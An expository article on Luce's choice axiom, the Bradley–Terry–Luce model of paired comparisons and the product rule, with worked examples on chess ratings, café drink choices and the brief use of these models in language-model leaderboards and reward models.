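# Luce's choice axiom, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and the product rule for paired comparisons

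## Paired comparisons, odds and the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model is a probability model for paired comparisons, in which one of two options wins. The options can be chess players, wines, gambles or answers written by a language model. Each option has a positive number called its strength, and the probability that it beats another option is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 with probability 3/4. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from a single condition on how people choose, now called Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. Statisticians use the formula to turn records of wins and losses into ratings. More recently, AI developers have used it to rank and train language models.

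### Why the same comparison can come out differently

A probability model makes sense here only if the outcome of a comparison can vary. In chess it does, since weaker players sometimes win. Judgements also vary, though this is less obvious. An observer who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions gives different answers. Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago explained this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by supposing that each look at a sample produces a slightly different impression of how good it is, and that these impressions scatter around a most common value. On any one occasion the observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression, so if the two scatters overlap, the sample that usually seems worse will sometimes win.

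Later experiments support the basic observation. *Stochastic choice and preferences* recounts that in 1969 Amos Tversky showed people 10 pairs of monetary gambles 20 times each, with decoy questions in between, and that a large fraction of them gave different answers to the same question. Forgetting might explain that result, but it can hardly explain why people also changed their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), where subjects were asked the same question several times in a row and were told beforehand that it would be repeated. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), puts the share of participants who still changed their answers at 71 percent. Some people may like to spread their choices, as the titles of both Agranov and Ortoleva papers suggest.

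People's judgements of language-model answers also vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers again after three days, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the figure helps illustrate what a choice probability is. Suppose that in every pair the person had a 0.8 chance of picking one particular answer, independently each time. The two sessions would then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement would also be 68% if people were certain about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. (The rating scale also allowed "about the same", which this arithmetic ignores.) Two rounds of judgements cannot distinguish these explanations; that would take many repetitions of each pair.

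The choice probability p(a,b) is the probability that a is chosen when only a and b are on offer. If ties are impossible, p(b,a) is 1 − p(a,b). For one person, p(a,b) is the proportion of times they would choose a in a long run of repetitions. For a population in which each member answers once, it is the chance that a member drawn at random chooses a. These are different quantities, even when they have the same value. If 300 people in a population of 400 choose a, p(a,b) is 0.75, but it could be that 300 would always choose a and 100 would always choose b, or that each person has a 0.75 chance of choosing a. One answer per person is not enough to tell these cases apart. If everyone were asked again, everyone in the first case would give the same answer, but only about 62.5% would in the second.

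Thurstone recognized the problem and treated the two situations separately. In his Case I, a single observer judges every pair many times. In Case II, each member of a group judges every pair once. To apply his method to Case II, he had to assume that impressions follow the same bell-shaped distribution across people as within one person. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or English composition. He wrote that it would fail if prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens split the group.

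### Odds, log-odds, strengths and scores

Probabilities are awkward to combine, so most work on paired comparisons uses odds. The odds of a over b are p(a,b)/p(b,a), the number of times a wins for each time b wins. If p(a,b) = 0.75, the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An even contest has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Swapping the two options changes only the sign of the log-odds, so the log-odds of b over a are about −1.10.

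Odds and log-odds describe a pair. Strengths and scores describe a single option, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the two levels. Write v(a) for the strength of option a. The formula is

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)),

and it follows at once that the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b). In the running example a could have strength 3 and b strength 1, or 6 and 2, or 300 and 100. Only the ratio matters. The score of an option is the logarithm of its strength, s(a) = ln v(a), so strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v(a) and substituting scores for strengths gives the second form,

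p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

This is the logistic form, named after the S-shaped logistic function, which converts any number to a probability. In this form, the log-odds of a pair are the difference between the two scores. Here the difference is 1.10 − 0 = 1.10, which the logistic function converts back to a probability of 0.75.

Chess ratings use the same scale in different units. In the usual version of Arpad Elo's system, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

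| Probability p(a,b) | Odds of a over b | Log-odds, or score gap | Gap in chess rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 798 |

The larger the gap between two scores, the less a further increase in the gap raises the probability. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing it from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. When the probability is close to 1, a small error in it therefore produces a large error in the estimated score gap.

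Multiplying every strength by the same constant changes no probability, so anyone who reports strengths has to fix the scale by convention. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which is the same as making the scores add up to zero. A player's strength is then the odds of beating an average player, who has strength 1. Other authors set one option's score to zero. The choice doesn't affect any prediction, but a score carries no information without a second score to subtract from it.

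Counting parameters shows how restrictive the formula is. With 20 options there are 190 pairs, and without a model each pair could have any choice probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 19 free parameters (20 scores, less one because the zero point is arbitrary) determine all 190 probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general count, n(n−1)/2 probabilities from n−1 parameters, and notes that no set of scores can reproduce a pattern like rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other.

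### Fitting strengths to a record of wins and losses

Strengths can't be observed directly, so people usually estimate them by maximum likelihood from a table of who beat whom. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives the probability of each recorded result, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. The fitted strengths are those that maximize this product. With two options, 75 wins in 100 comparisons give fitted odds of 75 to 25. With more than two, the condition for a maximum that Newman derives can be rearranged to show that the fitted strengths predict, for each option, a total number of wins over all its opponents equal to the number it actually had.

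In a made-up example, three options are compared in pairs, 40 times per pair. Option a beats b 30 times, b beats c 30 times, and a and c split their comparisons 20–20, so a has 50 wins, b has 40 and c has 30. The maximum-likelihood scores are about 0.34, 0 and −0.34. These give a a probability of 0.58 of beating b, compared with an observed proportion of 0.75, and a probability of 0.67 of beating c, compared with an observed 0.50. The fitted model reproduces each option's total wins but not the observed proportion for any pair. Maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores even when the model describes the data poorly, so the existence of a fit is no evidence for the formula.

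Beyond simple cases like this one, the strengths have to be found by repeated approximation. The classical procedure starts from arbitrary strengths and updates each option's strength in turn. For each opponent, it divides the number of meetings by the sum of the two current strengths. It then adds up these results and divides the option's total wins by that sum to get its new strength. The updates continue until the strengths stop changing. This procedure is slow, but Newman regrouped the terms of the equation to get an iteration that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

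Neither procedure works unless wins and losses link all the options. Lester Ford stated the exact condition in 1957: for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. If a player has won every game, a strength of 100 gives a higher likelihood than a strength of 10, and 1,000 gives a higher one still, so the estimate grows without limit. The same happens to a group that has won all its games against everyone outside it. And if two leagues have never played each other, multiplying all the strengths in one league by any positive number doesn't affect the fit, so the record can't be used to compare the two leagues.

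The usual solution is to add a little prior information. Newman suggests assuming that each player's chance of beating the average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In effect, this gives everyone one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average opponent. A player who has won 10 games out of 10 against average opponents then gets a finite strength of 11. This estimate depends partly on the assumption, and depends on it heavily when there are few games.

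### From chess tournaments to language models

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in a paper on chess that some authors date to 1928 and others to 1929. In most tournaments of his day, every player met every other the same number of times, and organisers ranked the players by games won, as Zermelo notes at the start of *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (translation, 2001). He was concerned with uneven tournaments, where counting wins is unfair because some players meet stronger opposition than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo wrote down the strength formula, fitted it by what is recognisably maximum likelihood, and worked out when a solution exists. He also proved that in an even tournament, where counting wins is fair, the fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their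 number of wins. He gave no argument for the formula itself.

Zermelo tried the method on the New York chess tournament of 1924, which Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to him in appreciation in 1929. After that, almost nobody noticed Zermelo's paper for a long time. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, say that it reached statisticians only in the mid-1960s, though Glickman found one brief citation from 1955.

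In 1927, Thurstone developed a closely related model in his psychological work on comparative judgment. He assumed that impressions of each specimen fluctuate according to a normal distribution (the bell curve), with the same spread for every specimen in the simplest version of his theory. The probability of choosing a over b then depends on the difference between two scale values, as in the logistic form, but through a slightly different S-shaped curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

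Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of him, and it was named after them. They were comparing experimental treatments rather than chess players. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to judge differences between treatments on the logarithms of the strengths. Elo's chess ratings, which rest on the same model, came into use in the United States in the early 1960s. Luce's short book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) gave a reason, which Zermelo had not, to expect the formula to hold for human choices. Decision Science News recounts that Luce proposed the choice axiom in this book. Some authors have since called the formula the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

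Fang and colleagues describe two uses of the Bradley–Terry model in AI. On leaderboards of language models, the options are the language models, and each comparison records which of two models' answers to the same prompt someone preferred. In a reward model, the options are individual answers. Raters, who may be people or models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers, and a neural network learns from these choices to give any answer to any prompt its own score.

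## How Luce's axiom yields strengths on a ratio scale

Luce's choice axiom applies to menus, which are sets of options that a person chooses from all at once. The pairs in the Bradley–Terry formula are menus of two. Here p(a,A) is the probability of choosing option a from menu A, and p(B,A) is the probability that the choice from A is in a smaller menu B contained in A. For paired comparisons, p(a,b) is short for p(a,{a,b}).

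Suppose that a regular customer at a café orders coffee on 60% of her visits, tea on 30% and milk on 10%. We can't work out from these shares alone how often she orders tea or milk when the coffee machine is broken, but we can if her choices obey Luce's axiom.

### The choice axiom and the constant-ratio rule

The axiom is the equation

p(a,A) = p(a,B) · p(B,A)

for every menu A, every menu B inside A and every option a in B. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, read it as a choice in two steps: the probability of choosing a from A is the probability of first selecting B from A and then choosing a from B. In the café, A is the full menu and B is tea and milk. The customer's choice from A falls in B with probability 0.4, and she chooses tea from A with probability 0.3, so without coffee she chooses tea with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4 and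 milk with probability 1/4.

The axiom can fail, even though it looks like the ordinary definition of conditional probability. By that definition, she had tea on three quarters of the 40% of visits when she could have had coffee but ordered something else. The axiom is about visits when there is no coffee, and on most of those she would have ordered coffee if she could. If she always fell back on tea, she would order tea on 90% of the visits without coffee, not the 75% the axiom requires. The axiom holds only if her second choices on the visits when she would have ordered coffee also split three to one between tea and milk.

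An equivalent condition is easier to check against data. Take any menu A that contains a and b, and let B be the pair {a,b}. The axiom gives p(a,A) = p(a,b) · p(B,A) and p(b,A) = p(b,a) · p(B,A). Dividing the first equation by the second removes p(B,A) and leaves

p(a,A) / p(b,A) = p(a,b) / p(b,a).

The odds between two options are therefore the same on every menu that contains both. This is the constant-ratio rule, also known as independence from irrelevant alternatives. In the café, the odds of tea over milk are 3 to 1 whether or not coffee is on the menu.

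The rule also implies the axiom if no probability is zero. Let B be a menu inside A, and let a be in B. The rule gives p(b,A) = p(b,B) · p(a,A)/p(a,B) for every option b in B. Summing over all the options in B gives p(B,A) = p(a,A)/p(a,B), because the probabilities p(b,B) add up to 1. Multiplying both sides by p(a,B) gives the axiom.

Neither condition constrains choices from pairs alone, because the only smaller menu within a pair is a single option, which is chosen with certainty. To test the axiom directly, an experimenter needs menus of different sizes. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, calls an experiment that covers every menu of two or more options a complete choice experiment. With n options it has 2ⁿ − (n + 1) menus, which is 4 for three options and 1,013 for ten. Without any theory, the 1,013 menus would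 have 4,097 free probabilities between them, and the axiom reduces that number to nine.

### Arrow's condition and Luce's defence of the axiom

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" is also the name of a condition in Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting. A voting rule turns individual voters' rankings into a group ranking. It meets Arrow's condition if the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a against b.

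Suppose three voters rank a first, b second and c last, and two voters rank b first, c second and a last. Under a rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, b beats a by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then move c to last place, a beats b by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. The rule therefore violates Arrow's condition, which compares elections with the same candidates but different opinions. Luce's constant-ratio rule doesn't apply here, because it compares the same chooser's choices from different menus, and c stays on the ballot throughout.

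Arrow also worked with a condition on menus, for choices that involve no chance. If someone's choice from a large menu is also on a smaller menu inside it, they choose the same thing from the smaller menu. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and many identify it with Arrow's independence principle. When Luce defended his own axiom in 1977, twenty years after he proposed it, he thought its greatest strength might be as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a natural version of Arrow's principle for choices that vary. On this view, Luce's axiom is partly a standard for consistent choice, so a person who violates it may be choosing badly.

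Ray wrote in 1973 that Luce's condition "falls in a different category altogether" from Arrow's because it deals with probabilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors connect the two by proving that choices obey Luce's axiom exactly when they meet two conditions. First, the set of options that a person sometimes chooses from each menu must obey a version of the weak axiom that allows several options to be acceptable. Second, the probabilities among those options must follow the conditional-probability formula.

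They take this as support for Luce, but the support is weaker than it looks. If a person chooses every option on every menu at least some of the time, the first condition holds automatically. Only the second condition then restricts their choices. It concerns proportions, which Arrow's principle does not restrict. Someone could choose tea over milk at 3 to 1 on one menu and 2 to 1 on another without breaking the weak axiom.

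Yellott gives a different argument, which starts from Thurstone's picture of fluctuating impressions. If someone can take one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, it seems reasonable that their chance of choosing coffee should stay the same when they are offered ten identical servings of each and can still take only one. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 meet this condition, since 60/(60 + 30 + 10) is still 0.6. Yellott proved that if each serving makes an independent impression, and the impressions of all servings scatter in the same way around their typical values, only the double exponential distribution meets the condition for every number of servings. This distribution also describes the largest of many random values under suitable conditions. Thurstone's model with this distribution satisfies the choice axiom exactly.

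The doubtful step is the assumption that each cup makes an independent impression. Ten indistinguishable cups of coffee might well all make the same impression. If they do, the chance of choosing coffee stays the same whatever the shape of the scatter, and the argument no longer singles out Luce's axiom. Adding extra cups of coffee and nothing else causes more trouble, and in 1960 Gérard Debreu based a well-known objection to the axiom on a case of near-copies.

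### From the axiom to strengths

Suppose that there are finitely many options, that the choice axiom holds on every menu, and that in every pair each option has some chance of winning. Luce's representation theorem is that each option a then has a positive strength v(a) such that, on every menu A,

p(a,A) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all b in A).

The first step of the proof is to show that every option on a larger menu has a positive probability of being chosen. Suppose a person never chose a from some menu A. They must sometimes choose another option, say b. Applying the axiom to the pair {a,b} gives p(a,A) = p(a,b) · p({a,b},A). The left side is zero, and the last factor is at least p(b,A), which is positive. So p(a,b) would have to be zero, which contradicts the assumption that no choice probability for a pair is zero.

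Next, let X be the menu of all the options, and set v(a) = k · p(a,X) for any positive number k. In the café, with k = 10, this gives strengths of 6 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for milk. For any menu A, the axiom gives p(a,X) = p(a,A) · p(A,X), so that

p(a,A) = p(a,X) / p(A,X).

The denominator p(A,X) is the sum of p(b,X) over the options in A. Multiplying top and bottom by k turns the right side into the formula with strengths. For tea and milk it gives 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4, as before. For any pair, it is the Bradley–Terry formula.

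Conversely, any set of positive strengths produces choices that obey the axiom. If V(A) is the total strength of menu A, then v(a)/V(A) = [v(a)/V(B)] · [V(B)/V(A)], which is the axiom written in terms of strengths.

Strengths can be defined even when there are too many options for one menu, or infinitely many. We pick a reference option r, give it strength 1, and define the strength of any other option as its odds of being chosen over r when only those two are offered. To find the probabilities on a menu A, we add r to A. By the constant-ratio rule, each option's odds relative to r are still its strength, so the odds between any two options in A are the ratio of their strengths. These odds stay the same when r is removed. Since the probabilities on A add up to 1, each option's probability is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths in A.

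The strengths are unique except for the choice of k. If two sets of strengths, v and w, give the same probabilities, then v(a)/v(b) and w(a)/w(b) both equal the odds of a over b for any two options a and b. It follows that w(a)/v(a) = w(b)/v(b), so the ratio of w to v is the same for every option. For example, multiplying strengths of 6, 3 and 1 by 10 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but changing only the 3 to a 4 alters some of them.

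The Bradley–Terry formula for pairs follows from the theorem, but it can hold even when the choice axiom fails. Suppose that when the café customer chooses between two drinks, her odds are 2 to 1 for coffee over tea, 3 to 1 for tea over milk and 6 to 1 for coffee over milk. These odds fit the formula with strengths of 6, 3 and 1. When all three drinks are available, she could still order coffee 50% of the time, tea 40% and milk 10%. Her odds of choosing coffee over tea would then be 5 to 4 instead of 2 to 1, which violates the axiom.

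Most records of choices contain only some of the possible menus. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* gives an exact test of Luce's formula for any such record. For example, the café might also sell juice, with strength 2, and the record might cover three menus: coffee, tea and milk; tea and juice; coffee and juice. The probabilities of coffee on the first menu, tea on the second and juice on the third have the product 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.09. In the opposite direction, the probabilities of tea on the first, juice on the second and coffee on the third have the product 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.09. A record fits Luce's formula exactly when the two products are equal around every such cycle of overlapping menus. For three pairs, this condition is the product rule.

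### What "twice as strong" means

A ratio scale is a set of measurements that is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. Length and weight are examples. Narens and Luce (1986) write that such measurement is unique once we choose a unit. A plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, but the number for its length depends on the unit.

Likewise, it is meaningful to say that the café customer's strength for coffee is twice her strength for tea, because the ratio is 2 whatever the value of k. The ratio means that she chooses coffee over tea at odds of 2 to 1 on every menu that has both. But it is meaningless to say that her strength for coffee is 6, or that it exceeds her strength for tea by 3, until someone fixes k.

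This does not mean that coffee is twice as good for her, or that she would pay twice as much for it. Someone choosing between €11 and €10 might take the larger sum 99 times out of 100 and the smaller one once by mistake. The strength ratio would be 99, though the larger sum is worth only 10% more.

Strength ratios also depend on how carefully people choose. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) models a person who has limited time to find out what the options are worth. If the person has no initial bias, each option's score is its value divided by a noise term that shrinks as the available time grows. If more time halves the noise, every score gap doubles and every strength ratio is squared. The café customer's strengths of 6, 3 and 1 become 36, 9 and 1. Her tastes haven't changed, but coffee is now four times as strong as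 tea, and she orders it 78% of the time.

The strengths are also partly a matter of convention. If we replace each strength by its square root and rewrite the formula to square the new numbers before adding them, all the probabilities stay the same, but the number for coffee is now 1.41 times the number for tea rather than twice. The strengths therefore form a ratio scale relative to Luce's formula. Without the formula, choices establish only the odds.

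Unlike strengths, scores have an arbitrary zero point and a fixed unit. The café scores are 1.79 for coffee, 1.10 for tea and 0 for milk, and a gap of 1 always means odds of e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. For temperature in degrees Celsius, both the zero and the size of a degree are matters of choice. We can meaningfully say that the gap between tea and milk (1.10) is larger than the gap between coffee and tea (0.69), but not that coffee has 1.6 times the score of tea, because adding 1 to every score changes the ratio.

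### Options that nobody chooses

This assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen over every other. With positive strengths, the formula can give a very small probability but never zero. In some choices, though, the probability seems to be zero. For example, someone offered either a €10 note or a €5 note, with no conditions, takes the €10. But it is hard to show from data that a probability is exactly zero, because an option with a 1% chance of being chosen will never be chosen in 100 independent choices about 37% of the time.

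Suppose a person compares three weights, a, b and c, and has to pick the heaviest. Neighbouring weights are hard to tell apart, so they pick a over b, and b over c, only three times in four. But a is enough heavier than c that they always pick a over c. Such patterns are common in research on just noticeable differences, and they contradict the choice axiom as stated above. The axiom implies that the person never picks c from the full set A = {a,b,c}, since p(c,A) = p(c,a) · p({a,c},A) and p(c,a) is zero. Applying it to b and c then gives 0 = ¼ · p({b,c},A), so they never pick b from A either, and pick a every time. But applying it to a and b gives p(b,A) = ¼ · 1, so they should pick b a quarter of the time.

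The theorem in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* describes what the axiom allows when some probabilities are zero. The options must fall into tiers, with people always choosing from the highest tier on the menu and following Luce's formula within it. If each of two options has some chance of being chosen over the other, both must be in the same tier, which is why the three weights don't fit.

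Luce's 1959 book has a second clause for these cases, which he left out of his 1957 statement of the axiom and his 1977 retrospective. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) sets out both clauses. Under the first, the multiplication formula applies only to menus where no option is certain to lose to another in a pair. Under the second, if some option is certain to lose to another on the menu, the chooser can delete it without affecting the probabilities of the rest. This removes the contradiction in the example with three weights. A person choosing from all three drops c, because a always beats it, and picks a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4.

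Horan reports that critics found this treatment of zeros "distinctly artificial", but he argues that it describes a natural way of choosing. In his model, each option has a strength and a range of values that includes it. The person first drops every option whose range lies entirely below the range of another option on the menu, then chooses among the rest in proportion to their strengths. The weights for a, b and c can be strengths of 9, 3 and 1, with each range running from the strength to five times the strength. The ranges are then 9 to 45, 3 to 15 and 1 to 5. Only the ranges of a and c do not overlap, so the person drops c whenever a is on the menu.

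Horan proves that choices fit this model exactly when they obey both clauses of Luce's axiom and one further condition. The condition is that if a beats b at least half the time, b beats c at least half the time, and one of these wins is certain, then a is certain to beat c.

If zero probabilities are allowed, some strength ratios may have no meaning. In the example, the ratio of a to c is 9 even though a always beats c, because a has odds of 3 to 1 over b and b has odds of 3 to 1 over c. If no chain of uncertain comparisons links two options, the choice probabilities don't determine the ratio of their strengths. Horan notes that Luce thought it reasonable to assume such chains exist when the options differ only in minor ways.

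Ahumada and Ülkü (2018) and, independently, Echenique and Saito (2019) went further with what is now called the general Luce model. Each option still has a positive strength, but on each menu only some options have a chance of being chosen, and the person chooses among these in proportion to strength. That set can vary from menu to menu without restriction. The model could describe a customer who overlooks milk on a long menu and notices it on a short one, or the reverse. The odds between two options are the same on all menus where both have a chance. But the shares on one menu no longer determine the shares on another, because an option that has a chance on the first may have none on the second. The model therefore loses much of the predictive power that made the original axiom attractive.

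### Rankings from best to worst and from worst to best

The choice axiom describes single choices. To extend it to rankings, Luce assumed that a person ranks options by choosing the best, then the best of what remains, and so on. He called this assumption the ranking postulate. If each choice follows Luce's formula, the result is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. The café customer ranks coffee first, tea second and milk third with probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45.

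She could also rank the options by choosing the worst first. In a pair, naming the worse option also identifies the better one, so the odds that she names milk rather than tea as worse are 3 to 1. If her choices of the worst option also obey the choice axiom, the strengths for these choices must be the reciprocals of the original ones, 1/6, 1/3 and 1, or equivalently 1, 2 and 6. She then names milk as the worst of the three with probability 6/9 and tea as the worse of the remaining two with probability 2/3, so the same ranking has a probability of 0.444 rather than 0.45.

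| Ranking, best to worst | Choosing the best first | Choosing the worst first |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, milk | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| Coffee, milk, tea | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Tea, coffee, milk | 25.7% | 22.2% |
| Tea, milk, coffee | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Milk, coffee, tea | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Milk, tea, coffee | 3.3% | 2.8% |

She puts coffee first in 60% of rankings when she works from the top and in 63.5% when she works from the bottom. But the two methods give the same probabilities for every pair. With either one, tea ranks above milk 75% of the time and coffee ranks above tea two-thirds of the time, so we can't tell from paired comparisons which method a person uses.

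Other strengths also produce this disagreement, because the two probabilities for the order a, b, c are equal only when v(b)² = v(a) · v(c). All six orders agree only if the same holds with each option in the middle, which requires all three strengths to be equal. Yellott calls a theorem of this kind in Luce's 1959 book the "irreversibility" theorem. It means that a person whose choices obey the axiom must, in general, produce different rankings depending on whether they start with the best or the worst option. Anyone who thinks the direction shouldn't matter has a reason to doubt either the axiom or the ranking postulate.

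Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, tested both assumptions. To measure the prestige of occupations on a ratio scale, they asked people either to compare occupations in pairs or to rank them. A failure of the postulate would not be evidence against the axiom, because people may choose as Luce supposed and still not build their rankings one choice at a time from the top.

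## The product rule and its equivalence to the Bradley–Terry formula

Paired comparisons alone can't test the choice axiom directly, but they can show whether the odds for different pairs are consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the café customer's odds of choosing coffee over milk must equal her odds of choosing coffee over tea multiplied by her odds of choosing tea over milk. This requirement is the product rule. If choices obey it for every three options, and no choice is certain, they fit the formula exactly.

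### Three forms of the rule

The first form says that odds multiply. For any three options a, b and c,

p(a,c)/p(c,a) = [p(a,b)/p(b,a)] · [p(b,c)/p(c,b)].

If coffee has strength 6, tea 3 and milk 1, the odds are 2 for coffee over tea, 3 for tea over milk, and 6 for coffee over milk, which is the product of the first two odds.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If x(a,b) is the log-odds of a over b, then x(a,b) + x(b,c) = x(a,c). Since x(c,a) is −x(a,c), this is the same as

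x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) = 0.

The left side is the cycle sum. For coffee, tea and milk it is 0.69 + 1.10 − 1.79 = 0. Each term is the difference between two items' scores, so the sum around any cycle is zero because every score is added once and subtracted once.

The last form uses probabilities instead of odds. Suppose the customer chooses once from each pair, and the three choices are independent. She might choose coffee over tea, tea over milk and milk over coffee, which is a cycle. Its probability is 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/7 = 1/14. The reverse cycle (tea over coffee, milk over tea, coffee over milk) has probability 1/3 × 1/4 × 6/7, which is also 1/14. In general, the rule says that

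p(a,b) · p(b,c) · p(c,a) = p(b,a) · p(c,b) · p(a,c).

Dividing the left side by the right gives three odds whose product is 1, so all three forms are equivalent as long as no probability is zero.

The rule allows cycles but requires them to be equally likely in both directions. This customer produces a cycle in a seventh of such trials, and someone with no preference would produce one in a quarter of them. The rule can fail even when the choices give a clear ranking. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.75, b beats c with probability 0.75, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The rule requires odds of 9 to 1 for a over c, but the actual odds are 4 to 1. The cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a has probability 0.1125, while its reverse has probability 0.05.

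According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the condition in 1955 under the name "transitivity of odds". Luce stated it in his 1959 book without naming it. The term "product rule" seems to come from a 1960 work by Estes, according to *Cycle conditions for "Luce rationality"* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025).

### Proof of the equivalence

One direction takes a single line. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b), and [v(a)/v(b)] · [v(b)/v(c)] = v(a)/v(c).

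For the other direction, suppose that the product rule holds for every three options and that no probability is 0 or 1. We pick any option r as a reference, set v(r) = 1, and let the strength of every other option be its odds against r:

v(a) = p(a,r)/p(r,a).

The formula then holds for every pair that includes r. For any other pair a and b, by the product rule, the odds of a over b equal the odds of a over r times the odds of r over b. The first factor is v(a) and the second is 1/v(b), so the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b), and p(a,b) = v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)).

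The café customer's strengths are 6, 3 and 1 with milk as the reference. Using tea instead divides each strength by 3, giving 2, 1 and 1/3, so only the scale changes.

Good's own derivation, as Hamilton and colleagues present it, also assumes that each option has a strength parameter and that the log-odds of a pair are a smooth function of the two parameters. The product rule then implies that this function is a difference between two scores. The proof with a reference option doesn't assume that strengths exist, so someone who accepts the product rule for all triples can't object to strengths as an extra assumption.

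Both the rule and its proof run into problems when one option is always chosen over another. In the earlier example of three weights, a beats b and b beats c with probability 3/4, but a always beats c, so the odds of a over c are infinite. The cycle equation is still defined, but it fails because one cycle has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 0 = 0 and the other 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. If a always beats b, b always beats c and a always beats c, both cycles have probability zero and the equation holds, but the choices don't determine how many times stronger a is than b. In *A stricter canon*, Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024) prove that if the cycle equation holds for cycles of every length, including those with zero probabilities, choices follow the tiered version of Luce's formula described earlier.

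### How many conditions the rule imposes

Ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine free scores, so the Bradley–Terry formula imposes 45 − 9 = 36 independent conditions. The product rule gives one equation for each of the 120 triples, so most of these equations are redundant.

The proof above applied the rule only to triples that contain the reference option r. With ten options, there are 36 such triples, and their equations imply the other 84. Luce and Patrick Suppes showed in 1965 that checking all the triples is sufficient. The 2025 paper by Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues gives the number that are enough for n options as (n−1)(n−2)/2. It also shows that a fraction (n−3)/n of the triples can therefore be left out, and that any option can serve as the one that the remaining triples share.

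| Options | Pairs | Free scores | Independent conditions | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 36 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 171 | 1,140 |

We can see the redundancy with four options, r, a, b and c, by adding the cycle sums for the triangles r–a–b, r–b–c and r–c–a. Each pair that includes r appears twice, once in each direction, so its log-odds cancel, leaving the cycle sum for a–b–c. If the first three sums are zero, the fourth must be zero too.

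This saving applies to exact probabilities. Observed proportions contain sampling error, so their cycle sums are unlikely to be exactly zero. Small departures can add up. If the three cycle sums that include r are each 0.2, the cycle sum for a, b and c is 0.6. A researcher who checked only the triples with r could therefore miss the largest discrepancy. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues say that no one has yet developed a suitable statistical test of their reduced set of conditions.

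### Records with missing pairs

Many records lack some of the pairs. Suppose a chess champion plays 100 games against each of nine challengers, who never play each other. The Bradley–Terry model has nine free scores, one for each pair in the record. Unless one player wins all 100 games of a match, the model fits any results perfectly, because each challenger's score is their log-odds against the champion. The fitted scores also give predictions for the 36 pairs of challengers, but these rest entirely on the product rule and can't be tested against the record.

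We can draw such a record as a graph, with a point for each option and a line between any two that someone has compared. The champion's record forms a star. A star is a tree, meaning a graph that links all its points without forming a closed loop, and the product rule imposes no condition on a tree of comparisons. Each additional pair among the challengers would close a loop and add one condition, so comparing all 36 pairs would restore the 36 conditions of the complete record.

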